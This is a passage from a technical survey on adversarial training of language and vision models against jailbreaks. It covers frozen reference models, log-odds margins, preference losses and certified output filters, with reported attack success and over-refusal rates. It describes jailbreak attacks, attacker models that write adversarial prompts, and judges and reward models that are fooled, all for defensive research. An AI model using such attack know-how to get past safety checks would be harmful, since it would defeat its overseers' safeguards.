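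A judge's mistakes matter most when something searches for them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that sample many responses and return the one with the highest learned reward among those that pass a learned safety test. It splits the responses that pass into truly safe ones and unsafe ones that the test wrongly accepts. The danger from the unsafe ones depends on how often a fixed reference policy produces them and how high their learned rewards are. A frozen model can therefore supply responses for a judge to assess, but any unsafe response the judge wrongly accepts would not count as unwanted, so it would never enter $Y_\tau(x)$.

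### A standard for good outputs

A reference model can also show the trained model what to do under attack. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, do this for image encoders such as CLIP, which turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software uses to classify or describe it. An earlier method, FARE, minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x) \big\|_2^2,$$

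where $\phi_\theta$ is the trained encoder and $\phi_{\theta_0}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The adversarial image should get the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. No labels are needed, and neither is a list of bad outputs, because any embedding far from the target is bad.

FARE can damage the encoder's performance on clean images, especially early in training and at large radii. LORE therefore adds a constraint on the clean image,

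$$\big\| \phi_\theta(x) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x) \big\|_2^2 \le \rho \, \big\| \phi_{\theta_0}(x) \big\|_2^2,$$

and a small second network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each image. Khodabandeh and colleagues call the image-dependent factor on the right the "tolerance margin". It has nothing to do with τ: it limits how far good outputs may drift, whereas τ decides which bad outputs count. The constraint also ensures that the cosine similarity between the image embedding and any text embedding changes by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$. That is a loose guarantee for ρ = 0.1, where it allows a change of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1.

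In practice the constraint helped more than this bound suggests. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained a CLIP encoder at a radius of 4/255 and tested it on 13 image datasets not used in training. Average accuracy on clean images was 50.2% with LORE, 44.7% with FARE and 64.0% with the original encoder. Under attack at the same radius, it was 22.5% with LORE, 18.2% with FARE and zero with the original. LORE still depends on the quality of the frozen original encoder, because training teaches the new encoder to repeat the original's mistakes on clean images.

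For language models, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, use a copy of the model itself as the standard. The copy, called the teacher, sees the original harmful request x, which it usually refuses. If it needs help, it also gets an instruction saying that the request is harmful. The trained model, called the student, sees an adversarial version x' and writes a response y. At each of the response's R tokens, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

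$$L_h = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{t=1}^{R} \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \big).$$

The full version also weights tokens to correct for changes in the student since it generated the response. Responses count only if a judge model scores them as harmful. A similar term on harmless prompts keeps the student from refusing everything. After one round of training, Llama-3-8B answered 75.6% of the safe prompts in a test of excessive refusal with this term, and none without it.

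This loss can teach the student to stop partway through a harmful answer. Let $K(w)$ be the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's complete continuations after a partial response $w$. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that the two models' chances of going on to refuse differ by at most $\sqrt{K(w)/2}$. If $K(w)$ is 0.02, the chances differ by at most 10 percentage points, but if it is 2, the bound is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The bound is also useful only if the teacher would recover from $w$.

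Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared their method (ASD) with DAT on 100 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests at least one of five attacks succeeded on, and what share of 250 safe but suspicious-looking prompts each model answered.

| Model | Defence | Requests broken | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
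| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8% | 44.0% |

On Qwen, part of ASD's gain may come from refusing more often. This does not explain the gain on Llama, where ASD broke less often than DAT and also answered slightly more of the safe prompts.

The comparison also exposes a weakness in any loss built around one safe answer s. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests from each Qwen model, and 99.66% of the DAT model's responses were identical. DAT had made the model's most common refusal more likely but other refusals far less likely, whereas ASD had made all of them more likely. A model can likewise lower $\ell_\theta$ by learning one sentence. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced the DAT model to begin with eight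 tokens of a compliant answer, its direct refusals disappeared, and most responses broke off or turned into nonsense.

*Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from AdPO despite the similar name, first trains a vision-language model to give safe answers under attack, then freezes it and uses it as the reference model in DPO. The model being trained sees the adversarial image, while the reference model sees the clean one. To get a low loss, the model being trained must prefer the safe answer under attack by more than the robust reference model does without an attack. The search for the adversarial image still uses the current model, so the attacks change during training even though the reference model is fixed.

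### The case for a frozen reference

The argument for building $Y_\tau(x)$ from a frozen model rests on three premises:

- Coverage: the reference model's bad outputs include those that an attacker could get from the trained model.
- Relevance: these outputs remain worth training against as θ changes.
- Cost: they are cheaper to find than fresh ones.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) offer a way to test coverage. They split a prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the query. They assume that the concept determines which responses are possible, and that safety training makes the harmful ones less likely without removing them from the model's support, the set of responses with non-zero probability.

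From this they derive a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but its strength depends on how well safety training works. For a given request, each possible model is a point in a space of probability tables. When harmful responses greatly outnumber safe ones, nearly all of that space is unsafe, so a model placed at random would almost certainly be easy to jailbreak. But safety training does not place models at random, and if it reliably puts them in the small safe region, out of the attacker's reach, the theorem's lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak falls to zero or below.

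The assumption about support is more useful here. Under this assumption, the later model can still produce the earlier model's harmful responses, which helps establish relevance but not coverage. Coverage requires the converse, that training adds no new harmful responses.

The equation behind the assumption does bear on coverage. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Su and colleagues use this to show that a response with non-zero probability under the reference model keeps a non-zero probability. Taking log-odds of the same equation gives

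$$\ell_\theta(y, x') = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y, x') + \frac{r(x', y) - r(x', s)}{\beta}.$$

If the reward ranks the safe answer at least as high as y under every adversarial input, the trained model's log-odds never exceed the reference model's. Every output that passes the margin for the trained model therefore also passes it for the reference model, so coverage holds.

That condition is hard to meet. Adv-RM shows that reward models can give high scores to very strange responses, and dividing by β magnifies such errors. With β = 0.1, a reward that overrates y by 0.5 adds 5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 148. So an output well below the margin under the reference model could be a serious weakness of the trained model. The equation also holds only for the exact solution of one kind of training. A model that later learns from new data could produce harmful answers that the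 reference model never would.

Coverage also depends on the kind of attack. Hu and colleagues distinguish prompts that exploit patterns common to most training data from prompts that exploit one model's quirks. In their tests, prompts written by the diffusion model to attack Llama-3-8B transferred to five other models much more often than optimised gibberish did. So a frozen reference model is a better guide to rephrased requests than to optimised strings. The direct test would be to attack the trained model and count how many of its harmful outputs belong to the reference model's set.

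A gap in coverage makes $Y_\tau(x)$ too optimistic, because it leaves out whatever the reference model never prefers. Other uses of a reference model err on the side of caution. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with a known one, measured on the reference policy's behaviour. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward for behaviour the reference policy never shows, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low, which makes training too pessimistic about unfamiliar actions.

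### Changing the reference term

Su and colleagues see the surviving harmful responses as a fault of the KL penalty, which pulls the trained model towards a reference model that still gives them. Their remedy, E-RLHF, changes the prompt that the reference model sees. For a harmful prompt x, the penalty becomes

$$\beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{safe}}) \big),$$

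where $x_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is a safer version of x, for instance the same request after a sentence asking for an ethical response. Harmless prompts stay as they are. In theory this removes any harmful response that the reference model cannot give to $x_{\mathrm{safe}}$. Since a softmax never gives exactly zero, the practical effect is a shift in the log-odds.

The DPO version shows this shift clearly. Suppose the reference model's log-odds of a refusal over a harmful answer are 2 for the plain request and 6 with the added sentence. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference, so its log-odds for the plain request are also 2. With β = 0.1, its loss starts at 0.69 under ordinary DPO but at 0.91 under the new version, where the model must gain 4 in log-odds just to match the reference.

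With the best of four added sentences, this change cut the average attack success rate across eleven attack methods, counting the plain request as one, from 42.00% to 36.95% on the HarmBench set of harmful requests and from 28.40% to 20.89% on AdvBench, while a score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. With the weakest sentence, the AdvBench rate rose slightly, to 28.98%, although Su and colleagues write that the method never fails. Adding the sentence to harmless prompts as well made safety worse, so the benefit depends on identifying the harmful ones.

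E-RLHF, ASD and Adversary-Aware DPO need a reference model that behaves safely, but $Y_\tau(x)$ needs one that can still produce bad outputs, because the set is empty if the reference model refuses everything. One frozen model with one prompt therefore cannot meet both needs well. A natural arrangement is to take the bad outputs from an early or deliberately unsafe model and the good ones from a copy that behaves safely.

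### How long a frozen set stays useful

Su and colleagues' assumption suggests that old bad outputs remain possible, but they may no longer be likely. Adv-RM needed a second round because its attack still worked on the reward model trained in the first. A set of bad outputs fixed at the start would have missed those new weaknesses. ASD's remaining failures also changed with training. By the seventh round on Llama, four attack methods no longer worked on any request, but repeating the plain request still worked on 5% of requests. More training on the old successes of those four attacks would have taught the model little about this weakness.

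The witness inputs can become outdated sooner than the outputs. An attacker may still be able to elicit a harmful answer with another prompt after the original one has stopped working, but the objective would then give that answer a low loss. Searching again for an input for each stored output would fix this without rebuilding the whole set, but would lose part of the saving.

Saving compute is a stronger reason to use a frozen set. For Llama, Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluated about 228,000 attack attempts in each of seven rounds, or about 1.6 million in all. A frozen set would need only one such search, and several training runs could share it. The model that supplies the bad outputs can also be small. Liu and colleagues generated AdPO's rejected responses with a language model about a fifteenth the size of the one they later protected. However, they attacked the image encoder, which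 they then moved from the smaller model to the larger one.

ASD freezes the teacher and the pool of attacks within each round, then replaces both with versions based on the latest student. Doing the same for $Y_\tau(x)$ would keep the set fixed for many updates, and each new reference model would add outputs that the previous set lacked.

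## The margin and which outputs it admits

Changing the reference model or lowering the margin can bring new outputs into $Y_\tau(x)$. An output y passes the margin τ if some adversarial input makes the reference model at least $e^\tau$ times as likely to give y as to give the safe answer s. With τ = 0, y must become at least as likely as s, and with τ = 0.69, about twice as likely. The margin can also be negative. With τ = −4.6, y needs to reach only a hundredth of the probability of s.

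### Raising the margin

An output that passes a high margin also passes every lower one, so for any τ' > τ,

$$Y_{\tau'}(x) \subseteq Y_\tau(x).$$

The witness input $x'_y$ for an output $y$ does not depend on τ, so $y$ contributes the same loss, $\ell_\theta(y, x'_y)$, at every margin that admits it. Raising τ can only remove outputs from the inner maximisation, so the robust loss falls or stays the same, as long as some output remains. Raising τ does not change the trained model, so a lower loss obtained this way does not mean the model is safer.

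Suppose there are three unwanted outputs, a, b and c, and the attacker has three adversarial inputs. The reference model gives these probabilities:

| Adversarial input | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Input 2 is the best witness for a, with log-odds log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. Input 3 is the best witness for both b and c, with log-odds log(0.25/0.20) = 0.22 for b and log(0.45/0.20) = 0.81 for c. The next table adds the trained model's log-odds at these inputs and shows which outputs pass each margin.

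| Output | Witness input | Reference log-odds | Trained log-odds | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.69 | −2.0 | in | in | out |
| b | 3 | 0.22 | 0.4 | in | out | out |
| c | 3 | 0.81 | −1.0 | in | in | out |
| Inner maximum | | | | 0.4 | −1.0 | none |

At τ = 0 the inner maximisation returns 0.4, attained at b, which the trained model is about one and a half times as likely to give as the safe answer. At τ = 0.5 the set no longer includes b and the maximum falls to −1.0, although the trained model is still more likely to give b than the safe answer. Taken alone, that maximum would wrongly suggest that the safe answer is more likely than every alternative. At τ = 1 the set is empty.

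The example is a hard case because the reference model's lowest-ranked output is the trained model's highest. If the two models ranked unwanted outputs in the same order, a high margin would remove only harmless outputs from the bottom of the list. But training with a KL penalty can easily change the order, because dividing by β magnifies differences in reward. With β = 0.1, a reward function that rates b 0.2 above c is enough to produce the reversal in the table.

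A high margin does make the search smaller. Suppose n unwanted outputs pass the margin under a single input x'. Each has a probability of at least $e^\tau \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x')$, and together they have at most $1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x')$, so

$$n \le e^{-\tau} \, \frac{1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x')}.$$

Under input 3, where s has probability 0.20, at most four outputs can pass at τ = 0, and two do. Raising τ by 0.69 halves this bound. But if a jailbreak cuts the probability of the refusal to one in a million, almost a million outputs can pass at τ = 0, so the margin alone does not keep the set small.

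A weak search can exclude outputs, much as a high margin does. If the search for witness inputs missed input 2, the best log-odds it found for a would be −0.69, and a would be excluded even at τ = 0. Since the search can only underestimate the reference log-odds, it makes sense to set τ somewhat lower than the level that matters. It also makes sense to evaluate at a lower margin than the one used in training. In the example, evaluating at τ = 0 would reveal the preference for b in a model trained at τ = 0.5.

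### When the set is empty

The maximum over an empty set is undefined, or −∞ by convention, which would make any average −∞. The objective for $Y_\tau(x)$ avoids this by assigning 0 to any prompt whose set is empty. But raw log-odds can be negative, so the robust loss can rise when a set shrinks to empty. In the example, the prompt's contribution rises from −1.0 at τ = 0.5 to 0 at τ = 1, where its set is empty.

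The simplest fix is to replace the log-odds $\ell_\theta$ in the objective with $\log(1 + e^{\ell_\theta})$, which is always positive and keeps the outputs in the same order. The prompt then contributes 0.91 at τ = 0, 0.31 at τ = 0.5 and 0 at τ = 1. The slope of this loss is 0.27 at a log-odds of −1 and about 0.00005 at −10, so it also weakens the push on outputs that the trained model already avoids.

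The average loss should run over all prompts, including those with empty sets. For example, two prompts with losses of 0.91 and 0.31 have an average loss of 0.61. If a higher margin empties the second prompt's set, dropping that prompt raises the average to 0.91, while counting it with a loss of 0 lowers the average to about 0.46.

If the set is empty, the model learns nothing from the prompt. We can first search longer for witness inputs, since the earlier search may have failed. If the set is still empty, we can lower the margin for that prompt alone, for example by always admitting the m outputs with the highest reference log-odds. With m = 1 and τ = 1, the example would admit c and return −1.0, which is an improvement but still misses b. If even the highest log-odds are very low, the reference model is probably too safe for this job and needs replacing.

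Some prompts will still have empty sets, and training can skip them. Their share should then appear next to the robust loss, since the loss can fall just because more sets are empty.

### The radius and the distance to the boundary

The perturbation radius ε limits the inputs an attacker may use, while τ limits the outputs that count. A larger radius therefore lets more outputs pass a fixed margin, but it does not always raise the objective. A larger A(x) may contain a new witness input for b, at which the reference model scores b even higher but training has made b unlikely under the trained model. The value that b contributes to the inner maximisation then drops below 0.4.

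In work on classifiers, "margin" often means a distance. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin of an image as the length of the smallest change that makes the classifier get it wrong:

$$d_\theta(x, y) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : f_\theta \text{ misclassifies } x + \delta \,\}.$$

This is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the correct class ties with another. It is a property of the trained model, whereas we choose τ. At τ = 0, if the reference model is a classifier and we count ties as errors, $Y_0(x)$ is non-empty exactly when the distance from the image to the reference model's decision boundary is at most ε.

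Ordinary adversarial training uses the same ε for every image. Ding and colleagues prove that, for a loss based on the difference between logits, an update with a fixed ε raises a lower bound on an image's distance to the decision boundary if ε is smaller than that distance. If ε is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink. So training may not increase the distance for the images closest to the boundary, where an increase is most needed.

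MMA training looks for each image's own boundary instead. It runs projected gradient ascent at some starting radius, then lengthens or shortens the resulting change until the image sits on the boundary. Lowering the loss at that point moves the boundary away. For a correctly classified image, the quantity to minimise is

$$\max\big(0, \; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x, y)\big),$$

so the image drops out of this part of training once its distance reaches the threshold $d_{\max}$. Images that the classifier already gets wrong receive ordinary training.

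Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images, measuring changes by their Euclidean length. After training with a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. In a separate test with a limit on each pixel, they compared several settings:

| Training | Clean images | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
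| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Radius rising slowly to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

Training with a fixed radius of 24/255 left the classifier guessing among ten classes, but MMA training still worked with an even larger threshold. TRADES, which trains for accuracy and robustness with separate loss terms, did better than MMA against small attacks. Still, a threshold was less risky when training adapted it to each example. That is a reason to let τ vary between prompts too, although nobody has tested this for $Y_\tau(x)$.

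*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) groups MMA and TRADES with other methods that enlarge the distance to the decision boundary, and notes that such methods typically let the user set a minimum distance. But Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training leads to an "unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions", which makes the classifier less accurate. Their method, Helper-based Adversarial Training, reduces this effect by adding deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data. They report a notable gain in accuracy with no loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same excess and uses a teacher model to keep the boundary at a moderate distance.

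Log-odds could have a similar problem. If a model is already a million times as likely to refuse as to give a harmful answer, another factor of ten adds little safety, but the extra training may teach it to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A limit meant to prevent this has to apply to the trained model's own log-odds. Raising τ would not reliably work, because τ applies to the reference model's log-odds.

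### The target gap in a preference loss

Preference training has a quantity of that kind, also known as a margin. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write the general loss as

$$-\log \sigma\big( r_w - r_l - \gamma \big),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, computed from the trained model's probabilities, and γ is the target gap between them. In SimPO, a method from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, each reward is β times the response's average log-probability per token, with no reference model.

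If the rewards differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 with γ = 0 and 0.69 with γ = 1. Raising γ thus increases the loss on every pair but removes none, whereas raising τ removes outputs and can only reduce the robust loss. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes target gaps of this kind as "soft penalties, not hard constraints on the policy". Pairs that fall short of the target stay in training with a higher loss than pairs that exceed it, which also stay.

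The SimPO loss never quite stops pushing, because it keeps falling as the gap grows. IPO, an alternative that Meng and colleagues tested, uses a squared loss:

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2.$$

This penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short, so it does act as a brake. The τ in this formula is unrelated to the margin of $Y_\tau(x)$, and a larger value means a smaller target. IPO did worse than SimPO in most of the comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, a Mistral-7B base model had a length-corrected win rate of 11.8% when trained with IPO and 21.5% when trained with SimPO. But the two losses differ in several ways, so this does not show that the brake caused the worse results.

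With SimPO, responses improved and then worsened as the target margin γ grew. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well when β was between 2 and 2.5. Sun and colleagues argue that no single target suits all pairs of responses. For example, when a user asks how to relieve work stress, it hardly matters whether the model prefers to suggest hiking at weekends or stretching during breaks, but drinking more alcohol is clearly worse than either. Their method, γ-PO, lowers the target for pairs that are close in quality and raises it for pairs with a clear difference, which improved scores by 4.4% on average over other methods.

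Khorasani and colleagues set the target for the reward difference according to how strongly human annotators preferred one response, and learn a scale for each prompt. They compare two ways of applying the scale. If the reward difference is 1.5, the target is 1 and the scale is 2, dividing the difference by the scale and then subtracting the target gives −0.25, so the pair misses its target. Subtracting first gives 0.25, so the pair meets it. A version that subtracts first and averages over tokens beat ordinary DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on 400 prompts.

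The order of subtraction and division would matter even more for τ. Dividing the reference log-odds by a prompt's scale before comparing it with τ changes which outputs pass. Subtracting τ before dividing lets the same outputs pass, because dividing by a positive scale doesn't change the sign of the difference.

### Subtracting the reference model's log-odds

*Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* uses a reference model to score attacks, with no threshold. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response s and a dispreferred response y. An attacker model writes eight variants of the prompt, and each variant x' gets the score

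$$R(x') = \ell_\theta(y, x') - \alpha \, \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y, x').$$

The defender is the model being trained, and α sets how much the reference model's log-odds lowers a prompt's score. The defender trains with DPO on the highest-scoring variant in place of the original prompt. The attacker also trains with DPO, learning to write prompts more like the highest-scoring variant and less like the lowest-scoring one. Scoring needs no separate judge because the two responses come from the dataset.

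The choice of α can change which prompt the defender trains on. Suppose the defender's log-odds are 2 and the reference model's are 3 under prompt P, while under prompt Q they are 1 and −1. With α = 0.2, P scores 1.4 and Q scores 1.2, so the defender trains on P. With α = 1, P scores −1 and Q scores 2, so it trains on Q. A high α favours weaknesses new in the defender over weaknesses both models share, even when the shared ones are worse.

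This is the reverse of what τ does, since a high reference log-odds helps an output pass the margin. To turn the margin into a soft score, we would add a multiple of the reference log-odds, which means a negative α. The experiments covered only values of α from 0 to 1.

At α = 1, the score is the difference between the two log-odds on which the DPO loss depends, so the highest-scoring prompt also has the highest DPO loss. This choice worked worst, even though it is the true inner maximisation over the eight variants. GPT-4o judged the defender's answers less harmful than the original model's in 65.0% of comparisons at α = 1, 75.0% at α = 0 and 83.3% at α = 0.2.

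One likely reason is that the defender starts as a copy of the reference model. With α = 1, every prompt then scores zero, so the first choice of attack is arbitrary. A second possible reason is that a difference from the reference model only weakly indicates what the trained model prefers. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the model gave the preferred response a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

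The best value of α is less certain than it appears from these figures. The comparison used 60 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 1.7 percentage points of the win rate, which was 71.7% at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.4. The peak at α = 0.2 could easily be partly chance.

There is stronger evidence that the whole method makes attacks harder. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. In the table, direct requests are plain harmful prompts, and GCG is the gradient-guided search for gibberish.

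| Training | Direct requests that succeed | GCG attacks that succeed | Unsafe outputs | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 67.5% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| DPO, no attacks | 32.5% | 58.8% | 2.1% | 29.3% |
| Attacker that does not learn | 31.3% | 55.0% | 1.3% | 31.6% |
| Full method | 11.3% | 41.3% | 0.4% | 40.9% |

Most of the gain over ordinary DPO came from training the attacker. But the full method also doubled the share of safe prompts that the model refused, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more prompts of every kind. The gains were smaller on Llama-3-8B, which was already much harder to attack. Direct requests succeeded 6.3% of the time instead of 7.5%, and attacks based on a few successful examples succeeded 6.3% of the time instead of 17.5%. The share of safe prompts refused barely changed, at 45.6% compared with 44.0%.

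### A threshold that gives a guarantee

Comparing two models' probabilities can also produce a proof. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a company whose chatbot should answer only questions on one subject, such as health. Alongside the main model L they use a small guide model G, trained only on text about that subject. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

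1. L samples a response y to the prompt x. Let N be its length in tokens.
2. VALID computes the ratio of L's probability for y, given the prompt, to G's probability for y without any prompt.
3. If $\log_2 \big( L(y \mid x) / G(y) \big) \le kN$, the user gets y.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all. If every response fails, the system declines to answer.

Call the combined system M. For every prompt x, however adversarial,

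$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test, M never returns it. If y passes, then $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$, so each of the at most T tries produces y with at most that probability. The bound does not depend on x, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

Suppose a forbidden response has 20 tokens and G gives it a probability of $10^{-40}$, or 0.01 per token on average. With T = 1 and k = 3, the bound is $2^{60} \times 10^{-40}$, about $10^{-22}$. With k = 7, it is $2^{140} \times 10^{-40}$, about 139, which is no constraint because probabilities never exceed 1. The bound is useful only when k is below about 6.6, the value at which $2^k$ equals 100 and cancels the 0.01 per token.

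The bound covers one exact response, so like any definition based on exact strings, it doesn't cover paraphrases. With k = 3, summing the bound over all forbidden responses of 20 tokens gives $2^{60}$ times the total probability that G assigns to them. The sum is below 1, and therefore informative, only if that total is below about $10^{-18}$. Emde and colleagues consider the full sum intractable and instead report the largest bound for any single response in a test set of off-topic text.

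The threshold grows with N because a fixed one would treat long and short responses differently. Emde and colleagues give an example in which L assigns each token a probability of 0.1, and G assigns 0.05 to each token of on-topic text and 0.01 to each token of off-topic text. The log-ratio is then 1 per token on topic and about 3.3 per token off topic. A ten-token on-topic response totals 10, more than the 6.6 of a two-token off-topic response, so a fixed threshold cannot separate on-topic from off-topic responses. A threshold of 2 per token separates them at every length.

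The margin τ has the same problem with language models. If a harmful answer has 200 tokens with an average probability of 0.4 each, and a refusal has ten tokens with an average of 0.8, the log-odds of the answer over the refusal is about −181, although the model gives the answer quite fluently. At τ = 0, the set would exclude almost every long answer. Comparing average log-probabilities per token, as SimPO does, gives a difference of −0.69, and we could set τ on that scale. But $e^\tau$ would then no longer be a ratio of probabilities, so the bound on the number of outputs would not hold.

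Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as L and a guide model of 184 million parameters. At k = 5.35, the test rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of medical ones. A smaller k gives a stronger guarantee but makes the test reject more good answers. To certify that no response in the off-topic test set had a probability above $10^{-5}$ under any prompt, they had to reject 15% of the medical answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, the score fell from 73.4% with no certificate to 66.7% with a certified bound of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$.

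These are good results for such a small guide model, but they measure whether responses stay on topic, not whether they are harmful. G often scores a sentence and its opposite similarly, so dangerous medical advice may pass. G also scores the response without considering the question. A guide trained on tax advice would accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often someone should shower, because it is a good answer to how often they should file a tax return. An attacker might also get L to begin its answer with a string that G happens to give a high probability, though the attacker sees only whether the response passed.

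VALID filters L's outputs but does no training, so L is still as likely to produce off-topic answers when the filter is removed. The guarantee holds for all prompts because G does not take the prompt as input. The reference model in $Y_\tau(x)$ does, so checking whether even one output passes the margin requires a search over A(x).

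## Why the inner maximisation is hard

Finding the worst adversarial input can be slow even for a small image classifier. The reachable set Z(x) is usually not convex, but this does not explain the difficulty, because for the usual losses the maximum over Z(x) equals the maximum over its convex hull.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set, written conv, is the smallest convex set that contains it. For the V-shaped set of points (δ, |δ|), it is the triangle with corners (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each point z in the hull is a weighted average of reachable points $z_i$, with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. If the loss is a convex function of the logits, as cross-entropy is, then

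$$L(z) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i L(z_i) \;\le\; \max_i L(z_i).$$

So for every point in the hull, some reachable point has a loss at least as high, and

$$\max_{z \in Z(x)} L(z) = \max_{z \in \mathrm{conv}\, Z(x)} L(z).$$

If the first logit in the V belongs to the correct class, the cross-entropy is 2.13 at (−1, 1) and 0.69 at (1, 1). At their midpoint (0, 1), which no input reaches, it is 1.31. This is below the average of the two ends, so including the midpoint does not raise the maximum. The argument fails when the attacker wants one class to beat all the others, as with the cat, dog and fox, because that class's lead over its strongest rival is a concave function of the logits.

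Replacing Z(x) with its hull would therefore solve the problem if we could describe the hull. But to find how far the hull extends in a given direction, we have to maximise a linear function of the outputs over the inputs in A(x), which is the attack itself.

The clearest example is a network with a single output. Its reachable set is an interval, which is already convex, and we only need its upper end. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes such a network for any graph, meaning a set of dots with lines between some of them. Each dot $i$ has an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of $|x_i - x_j|$ over all lines, where $i$ and $j$ are the dots a line joins. Each term takes two ReLUs.

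With the other inputs fixed, the output is convex in $x_i$, so moving $x_i$ to one of its ends, 0 or 1, never lowers the maximum we can reach. The best input therefore splits the dots into two groups, and the output counts the lines between them. Finding the largest possible count is a well-known problem called Max-Cut. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)

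Gradient ascent can fail even on a graph of four vertices joined in a square. The inputs (0, 1, 0, 1) give the maximum output of 4. At (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is only 2, but no small change to the inputs raises it, so a search that reaches this point stops there.

### What a margin changes

The hull argument requires every reachable point to count, but a margin admits only some of them. Suppose that for some unwanted output, the reference model's log-odds are δ and the trained model's are |δ| − δ, which are $z_1$ and $z_2 - z_1$ on the V. With τ = 0, only inputs with δ ≥ 0 satisfy the margin, and the trained model's log-odds are 0 at all of them, including the witness input δ = 1.

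If we take the hull of the V before applying the margin, the midpoint (0, 1) also passes. The reference log-odds there is 0 and the trained log-odds is 1, so the maximum rises from 0 to 1 because of a point that no input reaches. Applying the margin first and then taking the hull leaves the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the maximum is correctly 0. But this requires knowing which part of the reachable set passes, which is the hard part of the problem.

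The cut hull contains every reachable point that passes, so the maximum over it can overestimate the true maximum but never underestimate it. A proof that the maximum over the cut hull is low therefore shows that the true maximum is low too. However, training against the maximum over the cut hull may waste effort on an attack that does not exist.

A soft penalty does not remove the error either. Suppose we drop the margin and add λ times the reference log-odds to the trained log-odds, with λ ≥ 0. The highest score is then an upper bound on the true maximum at τ = 0. The score is 2 − λ at δ = −1 and λ at δ = 1, so the highest score is at least 1 for every λ. The best bound is 1, the same as for the cut hull.

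### An attack that solves 3-SAT

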